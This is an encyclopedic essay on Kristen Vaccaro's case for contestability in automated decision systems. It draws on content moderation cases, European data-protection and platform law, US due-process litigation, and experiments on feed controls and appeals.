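# Kristen Vaccaro on Contestability as a Design Principle for Accountable AI

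## Vaccaro's case for systems that people can contest

Contestability is a property that designers can build into systems that make decisions about people. It lets those people understand how the system decides, challenge the result, and help shape how it decides in future. The idea is used mainly in research on automated decision-making, where software decides, or helps an official decide, who gets credit or bail and which posts stay up on a social network, among other things. Kristen Vaccaro, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, has argued since 2017 that the people affected need a way to challenge a result as well as an explanation of it. She wrote her doctoral dissertation on configuration and control in social media systems. Most of her own evidence comes from content moderation, in which platforms remove or restrict posts and accounts under their own rules.

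### Four terms and one suspended account

Much of the argument depends on the differences between four terms that people often use interchangeably. An explanation is an account of why a system reached a particular decision. Transparency is disclosure of how the system works in general, including the rules it applies and the data it uses. An appeal is a request for someone to review a single decision after it has been made. Contestability, as defined above, goes further than any of these because it lets people contest how the system makes decisions. Researchers also use the term "decision subject" for the person a decision concerns, to distinguish that person from the expert or official who operates the system.

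*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from Facebook, which once required users to go by the name on their credit card, driver's license or student ID. Facebook used software to find accounts that broke the rule, and the software systematically flagged Native American users with surnames like Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. Lance Brown Eyes lost his account this way and later got his name back. He asked the *Washington Post*, "what about you and all the others they discriminated against?" Many other users also appealed individually, but the software went on as before. Facebook changed the process only after the community had gone to the press.

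Brown Eyes had some transparency, since Facebook had published its naming rule. Fuller disclosure would also have explained which features of a name triggered the software and whether anyone had tested it on Native American names before release. A reporter could have made good use of that information, but Brown Eyes would still have had no Facebook account.

An explanation would have told him that his surname, Brown Eyes, had triggered the suspension. He had more or less worked that out already, and confirmation alone would have given him no way to challenge the decision. The appeal helped him more because it restored his name, but it did nothing for other people with the same surname.

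The definition that Vaccaro and her co-authors give suggests how a contestable name check would work, though they do not describe one. Brown Eyes could have marked the suspension as a mistake within Facebook and said why. The company would have combined his objection with those of other Native American users and used them to change how the software treated such surnames, or what it accepted as proof of a name. A complaint form that changed nothing would not qualify, because the definition requires that users have some influence over later decisions.

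This matters most where a system's errors follow a pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues cite internal Instagram research that found automated systems were 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black, Indigenous and other users of color. Appeals correct these errors one at a time, and only for people who file. A company could count its successful appeals, notice that they cluster around certain surnames, and fix the software. An appeal process that worked this way would be part of a contestable system, but Facebook's evidently did not.

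### From "Algorithmic Appeals" to the 2019 workshop

Vaccaro first made the argument in "Algorithmic Appeals", a short paper she wrote with her doctoral adviser, Karrie Karahalios, for a 2017 National Science Foundation workshop on trustworthy algorithmic decision-making. This account relies on a summary by Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, not on the paper itself. Vaccaro and Karahalios looked at three settings in which people can already ask for a review: the courts, credit scoring and insurance claims. They wanted to learn how each setting makes a challenge possible and what difficulties an appeal system for algorithms would probably face. They concluded that to contest a decision, a person needs both to understand it and to have a system that supports the appeal.

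Credit decisions show why explaining a decision is not enough to make it contestable. In the United States, a rejected applicant has a legal right to the key reasons for the refusal. She can use them to work out what to dispute, but the refusal will stand unless somebody has a duty to hear the dispute and the power to change the result. She also needs the reasons to make use of a right of appeal, because without them she must guess at what to argue.

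Lyons and colleagues add that reviews of individual decisions may never expose a fault in the whole algorithm, such as a bias against one group. This limit bears directly on the Brown Eyes case. They suggest that third-party audits may be better at finding such faults, and cite "Algorithmic Appeals" among their sources on the point.

By 2019, Vaccaro had replaced "appeals" with "contestability" in her titles. On 9 November 2019, she and Karahalios held a one-day workshop on contestability in Austin, Texas, with Deirdre Mulligan, Daniel Kluttz and Tad Hirsch. It was part of CSCW, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on computer-supported cooperative work and social computing, where most of Vaccaro's work on contestability has appeared. In their proposal, *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (2019), the five organizers claimed three benefits of designing systems that people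 can contest.

The organizers' first claim was that contestability helps to surface values. Any decision system has built-in choices that its makers may never have stated, and objections reveal them. Facebook's name check, for instance, relied on an assumption about what surnames look like, and people whose surnames didn't fit could see that assumption most clearly. The organizers also expected contestability to bring a system's design and use into line with its context, which here would mean the naming customs of the people using the site. Their last claim was that contestability builds legitimacy among the people subject to a system's decisions. This is partly a prediction about attitudes, and Vaccaro tested something close to it in a 2020 experiment on appeals. The proposal presents all three claims as arguments for discussion.

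The organizers were frank about the obstacles. Many systems are opaque, some by design. To make one contestable, a designer has to reveal its embedded values accurately, explain how it makes decisions in terms that are meaningful to users, and give those users some influence over how it performs. Companies may resist this disclosure to protect their intellectual property. Disclosure can also help people cheat the system. If Facebook had told everyone which names its software flagged, users with real but unusual names would have known what to dispute, but impersonators would also have known which names to avoid. The proposal does not resolve this conflict, and a general answer is hard to see because the harm from gaming a system depends so much on what is being decided.

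A second abstract, in CSCW's official program, *Workshops* (2019), differs in emphasis. It presents contestability as a further remedy "alongside" transparency, for systems that users may not trust or may not want to engage with. Its example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, where the defendant cannot appeal the prediction in court. In such a case, the demands to explain the decision, protect the vendor's intellectual property and respect human rights conflict. The organizers also asked who should be able to contest a decision, and when, and named lay users, experts and regulators as candidates. They planned to borrow from fields where people already contest decisions, including health, law and insurance.

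They also hoped to produce a taxonomy of contestable systems. A list of questions that Lyons and colleagues brought to the workshop suggests the distinctions it would have needed to make. Can a person contest only the output that concerns her, or also the input data, the training data, the decision rules, or how developers arrived at the model? Does a human or an algorithm carry out the review, and would an algorithm simply return the same answer? If the reviewer finds that the system should not have used some information, can the system decide again without it?

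The workshop does not seem to have produced such a taxonomy. Neither Vaccaro's curriculum vitae of April 2023 nor dblp's bibliography of her computer science publications, which runs to April 2024, lists one. When another group organized a CSCW workshop on contestability in 2024, a shared vocabulary was still among their goals.

### Tools for experts

The idea is older than its use for social media. Vaccaro and colleagues trace it to early expert systems and "mixed-initiative" systems, programs that a specialist could negotiate with or correct to get a better result. Their references go back to a 1973 article on computer-assisted clinical decisions and to MYCIN, a rule-based medical program built at Stanford.

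Contestability as a named design principle is more recent. *Designing contestability* (2017), by Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, proposed it for "systems that evaluate human behavior" after the team designed a tool that automatically assesses psychotherapists and helps to train them. A manager could use such a tool to grade staff crudely, harming both therapists and patients. Hirsch's team made three recommendations for preventing this, which *Shaping Our Tools*, a 2020 book chapter by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, describes in some detail. First, developers should improve the tool's accuracy by releasing it in phases to expert users in places that encourage feedback. Second, they should make its scores legible, so that a therapist with a poor overall mark can break it into its parts and trace each prediction to what produced it. Third, they should watch for harm that shows only across many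 cases, by letting users ask questions and record disagreements with the tool, and by having the tool monitor itself.

Later writers correctly treat this as a tool for experts, but in this founding example the expert is also the decision subject, because the therapist is the person under assessment.

Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan make the fullest case that explanation falls short. A version of their chapter came out in July 2019, four months before the workshop that two of them helped to organize. They start from a change in how people build decision tools. Engineers wrote the rules for older expert systems, ideally drawing on skilled practitioners, and a practitioner could inspect those rules. A predictive algorithm derives its rules from data. In some types of model, such as neural networks, the rules are hard for anyone to make out, and access to the code and data may not help. The rules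 can also change over time, so the same patient may get a different answer later.

Explanation is the usual remedy, and here Kluttz and colleagues rely on Tim Miller's review of more than 200 social science articles on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that explanations are causal, contrastive, selective and social. Kluttz and colleagues apply these four properties to an imagined model that uses 500 features to rate a patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high. A causal explanation can show the doctor what led to a rating of "high" but not what put the patient at high risk, because the model has learned correlations. A contrastive explanation, of why the rating was "high" rather than "low", suits this kind of model better. The explanation must also be selective, because a list of all 500 features would convey almost nothing, and the features that matter may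 differ from one patient to the next. The social purpose of an explanation is to pass knowledge from one party to another, but some models are too complex for this to succeed. Research on whether explanations improve people's decisions has had mixed results.

They conclude that critical engagement with such systems requires "something stronger than transparency and explainability". If a hospital relies on explanation alone, a doctor who disagrees with the model has to go outside it, through an exception procedure or an appeal, which they call "out-of-band" activities. In a contestable system, she records her disagreement as she works, and the system uses her knowledge from then on. They admit this is still "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques". They point to existing software such as Google's What-If Tool, which lets users alter data and see how a model's output changes,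 but they note that such tools only supply information and would need an interactive design around them.

The argument is persuasive for doctors and lawyers, whose corrections draw on knowledge that the model lacks. It is harder to make for decision subjects. Brown Eyes knew his own name better than Facebook did, but a spammer who loses an account will also claim to know better, and a system that learned from every objection would learn from the spammer's too. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan do count decision subjects among those whose interests a contestable system should serve, but their chapter is about professionals and leaders, and they largely don't address self-interested or dishonest objectors.

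### Contestability or contestation

Lyons and colleagues thought experts and decision subjects differed enough to need separate terms. In their paper for the 2019 workshop, "designing for contestability" means letting expert users explore a machine learning system and give it feedback to improve decisions. They use "designing for contestation" for giving decision subjects the means to appeal, which need not involve interacting with the algorithm. For some decisions, they argue, such interaction may be inappropriate. Decision subjects need enough information to mount a meaningful challenge and an effective process to hear it. Lyons and colleagues took as their model administrative law, under which people challenge the decisions of government departments.

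Two years later, Vaccaro and colleagues distinguished contestability from appeals differently. They used Kluttz and Mulligan's definition of contestability, "mechanisms for users to understand, construct, shape and challenge model predictions", and added that it is "in band", meaning built into the system itself, whereas appeals may come later and go through outside channels. They observed that most work on contestability had concerned expert users. To extend it to everyone else, they asked ordinary social media users to design contestable systems.

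Lyons and her co-authors sort challenges by who makes them, while Vaccaro and her co-authors sort them by where they go and what they can change. The two schemes agree on many cases. A doctor who corrects a diagnostic model is an example of contestability under both. A Facebook user who asks for a review of a deleted post is making an appeal, which Lyons would classify as contestation. The schemes differ on ordinary users who help to revise a platform's rules from the inside, which is the central case for Vaccaro in 2021 but has no obvious place in the 2019 distinction.

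The 2021 paper defines contestability by contrast with appeals, a change from Vaccaro's earlier usage. "Algorithmic Appeals" had asked for systems that support appeals, and the 2019 conference program gave the lack of a right to appeal in court, an external channel, as an example of the problem. Under the 2021 definition, a mechanism for contesting decisions is inside the system and can change how the system decides. The second requirement seems to matter more. The appeal form on Facebook's own site was inside the system by any ordinary standard, but the appeals changed nothing beyond the individual case, while the newspapers got the process changed from outside. There is still a practical reason to want the mechanism inside, since a small group of users should not have to interest a newspaper before a company corrects its software.

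The older word, "appeal," still has some merit. A system could, in principle, have learned from Brown Eyes's objection and spared everyone after him while leaving his own account suspended. To get it restored, he would have needed an appeal and somebody to decide it.

### Beyond the single system

CSCW hosted another workshop on the subject in San José, Costa Rica, in November 2024, with Henrietta Lyons among its twelve organizers. In their proposal, *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024), the organizers credited earlier research with real progress but found its focus too narrow. Researchers had mostly asked how people could contest the design or outputs of an AI system within particular domains, and the organizers cited Vaccaro's 2021 paper on content moderation as an example. They wanted to look at the whole value chain, the sequence of activities and organizations that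 produces an AI system and puts it to use. It runs from the extraction of raw materials through data centers, data collection and model development to the effects on people and the environment. Poor working conditions or the improper collection of personal data can do harm long before a system makes a decision about anyone, and a person who can challenge only the decision cannot contest those earlier harms.

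The longer view also makes it harder to tell whom to challenge. A chain of organizations may have produced the disputed output, which Balayn and colleagues call the "many hands problem." Brown Eyes faced a simpler case, since Facebook wrote the naming rule, ran the software and heard the appeals. Suppose a platform had bought its name-checking model from a supplier, which had trained it on data from a third company. The platform could restore an account and still be unable to correct the model. Contestability in Vaccaro's sense would then depend on contracts between companies that the user has never heard of.

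In their workshop proposal, Balayn and her colleagues ask whether contestable AI should include protests like those by activists in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands against the building of data centers. The 2021 definition excludes such protests because they are not built into any system. Including them would turn contestability from a design property into something closer to politics, but it would also make room for challenges by whole communities, which reviews of individual decisions tend to leave out. Balayn and her colleagues leave the question for discussion at the workshop.

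Vaccaro was not among the organizers in 2024. She gave invited talks on contestability in content moderation at MIT, Stanford and the University of Michigan in 2020 and 2021, but dblp lists no other paper by her on contestability between the 2021 study and April 2024. The closest in subject is a 2023 paper with Nazanin Sabri and others on the challenges of moderating social virtual reality.

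## Due process, the GDPR and the right to challenge an automated decision

Courts and governments had procedures for challenging official decisions long before software made such decisions. These procedures rest on due process, the principle that an authority must give anyone it decides against notice, reasons and a fair chance to respond. Vaccaro draws on this tradition as a designer. In "Algorithmic Appeals", she and Karahalios looked at courts to see how an appeal works, and the 2021 paper on content moderation mentions European data protection law in one sentence. The claims about what the law requires and where it falls short come mostly from judges and legal scholars.

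### A score the teachers could not check

The Houston Independent School District rated its teachers with the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical method that estimates how much a teacher has added to students' academic growth. The district used the scores to end some teachers' contracts. A private company owned EVAAS and treated its source code and method as trade secrets, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. Lyons and colleagues recount that a group of teachers and their union sued, arguing that without this information they could not "meaningfully challenge" their dismissals.

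In May 2017 a federal judge agreed that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The district settled later that year. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a successful claim that the district had violated the Constitution, which slightly overstates the outcome, since no trial took place.

According to the ruling, the district had told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score, because changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everybody else's results. This matters to designers because a teacher with full access to the formula could have proved an error and still been unable to get it corrected.

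The judge did not order the company to publish its formula, either. He wrote that if a public agency relies on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The organizers of the 2019 workshop had left open the conflict between disclosure and intellectual property. The Houston ruling gives one answer for public bodies, which is that an agency shouldn't dismiss people over a score it can't explain.

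However, the constitutional right to due process binds only governments. Lance Brown Eyes could not have brought the teachers' claim against Facebook because Facebook, unlike a school district, is not part of government.

### Australian administrative law as a checklist

Lyons and colleagues wanted a model that designers could apply more widely, and took one from Australia, where Lyons had worked in several government departments. Australian officials decide who gets welfare, a visa or a licence, and their decision-making, like an algorithm's, is largely hidden from the public. Over about 40 years, the country has refined a system for challenging these decisions. The three authors picked out the features that help or hinder a challenge and wrote design questions for each. They worked informally, drawing on Lyons's legal training and some brainstorming, so the result is closer to a checklist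 than to a tested framework.

| Element | In Australian law | Question for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Only someone the decision affects can seek review, and a tribunal can review only what legislation allows | Who may object, and to which decisions? |
| Fair hearing | Best practice is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let her respond | Can she answer before the system acts? |
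| Notice | Officials tell her the decision and how to start a review | Where will she learn of the decision, and of the way to challenge it? |
| Statement of reasons | On request, she gets the findings of fact, the evidence and the reasons | What can the system produce that would serve the same purpose? |
| Review | The agency usually reviews its own decision first, and an outside tribunal or court may follow | Who reviews, and does anyone outside the organization get a say? |
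| Remedies | Some reviewers can make a new decision, while a court can only send the old one back | What can the reviewer change? |

The questions are more useful for some systems than for others. A platform can't always hold a hearing before it removes a video of a killing, because the delay would cause harm. Facebook's name check wasn't urgent, so the company could have told Brown Eyes that his surname looked false and waited a week for an answer before suspending him.

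Providing a statement of reasons poses a different problem. Lyons and colleagues doubt that an opaque model, or an official using one, could easily produce the findings and evidence it contains. They suggest that the person affected may not need all of that information. A counterfactual explanation, which tells her what change in her circumstances would have changed the result, can give her grounds to challenge the decision without revealing how the model works.

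The legal distinction between merits review and judicial review also applies well to platform appeals. In a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, law and policy to decide whether the decision was right, while in a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful. Facebook's appeals resembled merits review. A reviewer could decide that Brown Eyes was using his real name, but Native American users had no way within Facebook to argue that its method of looking for false names was unfair.

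Lyons and colleagues caution that an algorithm may not need a system as elaborate as the Australian one, and that some parts of it may not transfer. They recommend the full system where a decision affects someone's rights and interests.

### Article 22 and the three safeguards

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers private companies as well. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

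A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still provide safeguards. Under Article 22(3), these must at least allow the person affected to obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer looks at a score, considers the rest of the file and refuses the loan, Article 22 does not apply, however much the score influenced her. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The decision must also have a significant effect, which makes the article an uncertain protection for social media users.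 An artist who loses the account through which she sells her work might qualify, but someone whose comment is removed probably would not.

In a 2019 paper on contestable systems, the legal scholar Marco Almada examined what a right to human intervention requires of software. According to Lyons and colleagues, he argued that a system must, at minimum, be built so that users and third parties can effectively bring a human into a particular decision. He thought designers could learn how to do this from work on privacy by design. Vaccaro and colleagues cite him for the broader point that the law can properly protect people's data rights only if people have a way to contest automated decisions.

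Houston shows why Almada is right about this. If the district had given a teacher every safeguard in Article 22(3), a human would have read her objection and perhaps agreed with it, but the district would still have had to rerun the entire analysis to correct her score. A right to contest is worth little if the software keeps no record of the inputs it used or gives staff no way to override a result, and it is much easier to provide for both before the system is running. This is the strongest legal argument for treating contestability as a matter of design, but it is Almada's and supports only part of what Vaccaro asks for, because Article 22(3) lets people contest decisions about themselves without giving them any influence over how the system treats the next person.

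### Explanation in the service of a challenge

Vaccaro and Karahalios said in 2017 that a person needs to understand a decision in order to contest it. The Court of Justice made the same connection in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice how much that covers.

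The Court reasoned that people need the information so that they can use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision. The agency therefore had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since she could make little use of either. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have altered the result.

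The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the customer may see. This burdens the company less than the Houston ruling burdened the school district, because the secret stays out of public view and the company can keep using its system.

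The judgment treats explanation as a means of challenging a decision, but gives much less detail about the challenge itself. The GDPR gives a company one month to tell a person what it has done about their request, and up to two more if the request is complex. It does not specify what qualifications the human reviewer needs or how to reconsider the decision. Anyone building a system has to decide both, and a company that would rather not hear objections can choose unqualified reviewers or a poor review process.

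### A revision still under negotiation

Article 22 had not been amended by early December 2026, but EU legislators were working on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The digital rights network EDRi objected in its March 2026 position paper, *GDPR position Omnibus*, that the proposal would change Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a rule that companies may automate decisions if they meet certain conditions.

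Several member states wanted to keep the prohibition, and the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate, moved in that direction. Its April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise text that keeps the prohibition as an individual right. Under the Council's June draft mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, as companies wanted. A lender's software could therefore count as necessary even if its loan officers could have made the decision. If several automated methods work equally well, the lender should choose the least intrusive.

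The dispute is mainly about when companies may automate decisions, not about the three safeguards. The safeguards could still become more important, because a wider contract exception would leave more people with only the right to object afterwards as protection.

The member states agreed on their position in October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament also had a position. That may take a while, because Parliament's negotiations have paused over divisions in its largest group, the center-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation.

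### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

For content moderation, the more important European law is the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. A platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's own rules must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must disclose any use of automated means. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain through the platform's internal system, electronically and free of charge. The platform must handle complaints promptly and without discrimination or arbitrariness, and reverse its decision if the complaint shows good grounds. Small companies are generally exempt.

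The Act also forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means, and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Software may still take down the original post with no human involved. The rule on complaints addresses a question that Lyons and colleagues raised, whether an algorithm reviewing its own decision would simply repeat it.

A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, though its decisions aren't binding. The Act covers nearly everything on the Australian checklist except a hearing before the decision. It lets a wide range of people complain, including those who reported a post that the platform left up. It also partly addresses the problem of spammers who object to everything, by requiring platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded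 ones.

Brown Eyes would have done better under these rules than under Facebook's. He would have received reasons for the decision, a complaint procedure involving a person, and access to an outside body. But Article 20 is about reversing particular decisions, so Facebook could have complied with it without changing its name check.

### Six lawsuits against platforms

The Digital Services Act and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment both rest on the assumption that people who know more about a decision are better able to fight it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined whether this holds in 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields including employment, housing, credit and government benefits. Stewart distinguishes explanation from evidence. A loan applicant who learns that she has too much debt has an explanation. She has evidence if she can check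 the figure, compare herself with other applicants, or see whether a different figure would have changed the result.

Of the 109 completed cases in which challengers had at least partial access to evidence, they won or obtained a substantial settlement in 101. Challengers without access succeeded in 1 of 11. The one success was in California, which reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry, much as Facebook gave way after Native American users went to the press. The quality of the explanation hardly mattered. Challengers with access to evidence succeeded more than 90% of the time whether the explanation was good, partial or missing, and the four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

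Stewart concedes that these numbers don't prove that evidence wins cases, because lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove and strong cases may be the ones that obtain evidence. One person did all the coding, and the totals differ slightly from table to table. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, but plaintiffs who can do that are likely to have a better case anyway.

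By contrast, all six platform cases failed, even though Stewart coded them as having full access to evidence. Stewart concludes that a challenge must meet a procedural condition, that the person can get evidence, and a doctrinal one, that the law recognizes her claim. In Stewart's account, the platform cases failed the doctrinal condition because of Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

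The conclusion is sound, but the six cases support it less directly than Stewart suggests. The Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* on the ground that the plaintiffs had not made out a claim that Twitter aided a terrorist attack, not on Section 230. Courts also disposed of all six cases at the pleading stage, before plaintiffs normally see a company's records, so probably no one had fully examined the algorithms. This still supports the argument about doctrine. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and the plaintiff loses anyway where immunity applies, so more evidence about the algorithm would not have saved those claims.

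Unlike Brown Eyes, the plaintiffs sued over material that platforms had carried or recommended, not to recover a deleted post. They or their relatives were victims of terrorist attacks, a racist shooting, an overdose and online harassment. But Section 230 also protects platforms when they remove material, so an American user who sues over a suspension can expect similar trouble. Without a law like the Digital Services Act, she depends on whatever procedure the platform chooses to provide.

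### A right to test the decision

As a remedy, Stewart proposes a right called counterfactual interrogation, which people could use without going to court. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case and see how the score changed. The organization would have to run the tests on the same version of the model it had used to decide her case, but it would not have to reveal the model's code or training data.

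Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old whom a hiring program rejects because she scores 0.42 and the passing score is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, which gives her grounds for an appeal. The employer doesn't automatically have to hire her, but it has to explain why the year should matter. Smaller changes could also be grounds for an appeal, such as a shift of more than 15 percentile points in her ranking, or several results that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

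Stewart's proposal goes further than the Court of Justice did in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Under that ruling, the company may choose which variations to tell the customer about, and it has little reason to choose an embarrassing one. Stewart would let the customer choose, so Brown Eyes could have entered "Brown" and then "Brown Eyes" and shown Facebook the difference.

A spammer could use the same tool to find wording that gets past the filter. Fifty queries may be plenty for someone who only needs to disguise one advertisement, and a person with many accounts would get 50 for each, though Stewart expects the limit to prevent this. Perhaps because of this risk, Stewart puts content moderation in a middle tier, where users would get limited access or work through a representative. Companies could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers did with emissions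 tests. To address this, Stewart proposes that regulators run their own unannounced tests. Nobody has yet tried the scheme, and Stewart accepts that many people would need professional help to use it.

### Individual challenges and audits

Each of these rights lets one person dispute one decision, so a system can satisfy all of them and still keep its underlying fault. One example is the automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, that the Australian government used from 2015 to claim back welfare payments. It averaged people's annual income, a method that had no proper legal basis. Some recipients appealed, and from 2017 members of the administrative tribunal ruled in their favor. The department accepted those losses without appealing, which kept the rulings from becoming more widely known, and went on sending out debts until late 2019. A royal commission set out the whole history in 2023.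 Lyons and colleagues had recommended this system of appeals as a model, and it did work for the people who appealed.

Lyons and colleagues had recommended audits for faults of this kind. An Australian ombudsman can investigate problems that no single case would reveal, and an outside auditor could do the same for an algorithm by measuring its performance against preset goals, including fairness. An auditor could have quickly found the fault in Facebook's name check by running a few thousand real Native American surnames through it, even if no one had complained.

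However, audits can't replace appeals. As Stewart points out, a job applicant who reads that a hiring tool has a 3% disparate impact on people like her still doesn't know whether it treated her wrongly, and the finding won't get her an interview. Audits and appeals work better together, because her test results can give a regulator a reason to investigate, and the regulator's findings can support the next applicant's appeal.

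The Digital Services Act already requires some of each. The largest platforms must have a complaint system, assess each year the risks their services create, including risks from how they moderate content, and pay for an independent audit. They must also publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision. Contestability in Vaccaro's sense would also require a run of successful complaints about, say, surnames to lead to changes in the software that caused them, which the Act does not explicitly require.

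## Experiments on controls and appeals

The organizers of the 2019 workshop expected contestability to build legitimacy among the people subject to a system's decisions. One way to test this is to give some people a way to influence a system, withhold it from others, and ask both groups what they think. Vaccaro had already tried something similar with social media feeds, and the results gave her reason to interpret such answers cautiously.

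### A slider that shuffled the feed

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and her co-authors studied how people perceive settings whose effects are hard to check. They showed Twitter users a feed, ten posts at a time, with a slider labeled only "Popularity". One version of the slider filtered the feed by popularity, while another brought up random posts when moved. The team ran one study with interviews and a second online, and participants rated the feed under more than one condition.

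Compared with no slider, the random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, and people were as satisfied with it as with the working one. In UC San Diego's *Meet computer scientist Kristen Vaccaro and the science of social media* (2021), Vaccaro compared such settings to the Close Door button in an elevator, which may not do anything.

Users often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match what they had asked for, whether or not their slider worked. They also found ways to explain how unexpected posts fitted the setting. This is a problem for anyone who relies on users to report faults, because users who think they set the slider wrongly won't complain that it is broken.

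The team also asked how people control their real feeds. The platforms' settings had little effect on how satisfied people were, and many had resorted to tricks such as scrolling quickly past content they didn't want.

### A second test finds a smaller effect

Vaccaro later helped to repeat the experiment, and most of the effect disappeared. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from 762 adults recruited from a panel that represents American households. Each person chose some topics, such as sports or news, and browsed a Twitter feed on them for 60 seconds. Some had a working popularity slider, some had a random one, and some had no control. Another group had no control and a shuffled feed, to test whether people simply enjoy variety. The last group had a button that swapped the first two threads, to test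 whether people enjoy clicking on things.

The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in 2018. That difference was between the group with the working slider and the group with a shuffled feed and no slider, so the random slider's own effect was probably smaller.

Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Those who did were probably a little more satisfied, and using the random slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Neither the shuffled feed nor the swap button had a comparable effect. Hsu and colleagues think the best explanation is that people who expect a slider to improve their feed tend to feel that it has, though they don't call this proof.

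They also tried to get closer to the original design by studying 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds. This time, more than 60% of those with a slider used it, but on average the working slider did not change satisfaction compared with having no slider.

The ten-post limit may explain much of the gap between the two experiments. In 2018, people saw only ten tweets unless they moved the slider. Even a slider that worked at random was useful because it brought up new tweets, so it may not have been a true placebo. In the later study, people could keep scrolling until their minute ran out.

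The new result weakens the claim that a fake control makes people much happier, but satisfaction is still a poor test of whether a control works. People's ratings did not reliably distinguish the working slider from the random one in either experiment. A company that surveyed its users would have learned almost nothing about whether its slider worked as labeled. It could have found out by checking whether the posts became more popular as the user moved the slider.

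Asking people whether they feel in control is not much better. Among the people browsing their own feeds, those who had a slider and never touched it felt more in control than those without one, but they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people understand the question in two ways. Someone who leaves the slider alone may mean that she could change the feed, while someone who has used it may mean that she did.

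Appeals are easier to check than sliders, at least for the person who files one. Lance Brown Eyes could see whether Facebook had given him his account back. He couldn't see whether his objection had changed how the software treated anyone else, which is what contestability adds to an appeal. A box inviting users to help improve the name check would have looked the same to him whether or not anyone at Facebook read the responses. Facebook has misled users about a setting before, when it let them restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used, which led to a $5 billion settlement.

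### The 2020 experiment on appeals

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested whether an appeal improves how people see an automated decision against them. In a large online experiment on content moderation, participants responded to hypothetical scenarios. Some could appeal the decision in one of several ways, while a comparison group could not.

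The researchers measured "FACT perceptions", meaning how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the algorithm's decision and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions over having no appeal, which surprised the researchers.

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), a later paper about Reddit, reports that appeals in the earlier experiment could not change the unfavorable outcome, whatever participants wrote.

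People who move a random slider get new posts and can persuade themselves that these are better, while people who lose an appeal get the same decision again, which is hard to misread. This may be why an appeal failed to placate people when a random slider had done so two years earlier. The two experiments measured different things, so this is only a guess, but it suggests that people are harder to placate with an appeal that changes nothing than with a setting that works at random.

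Many people used the appeal form as intended and contested the decision, defending what they had done or supplying context that the system lacked. Others objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation to do it, or the inconsistency of the system as a whole. Many asked for a human to review the case.

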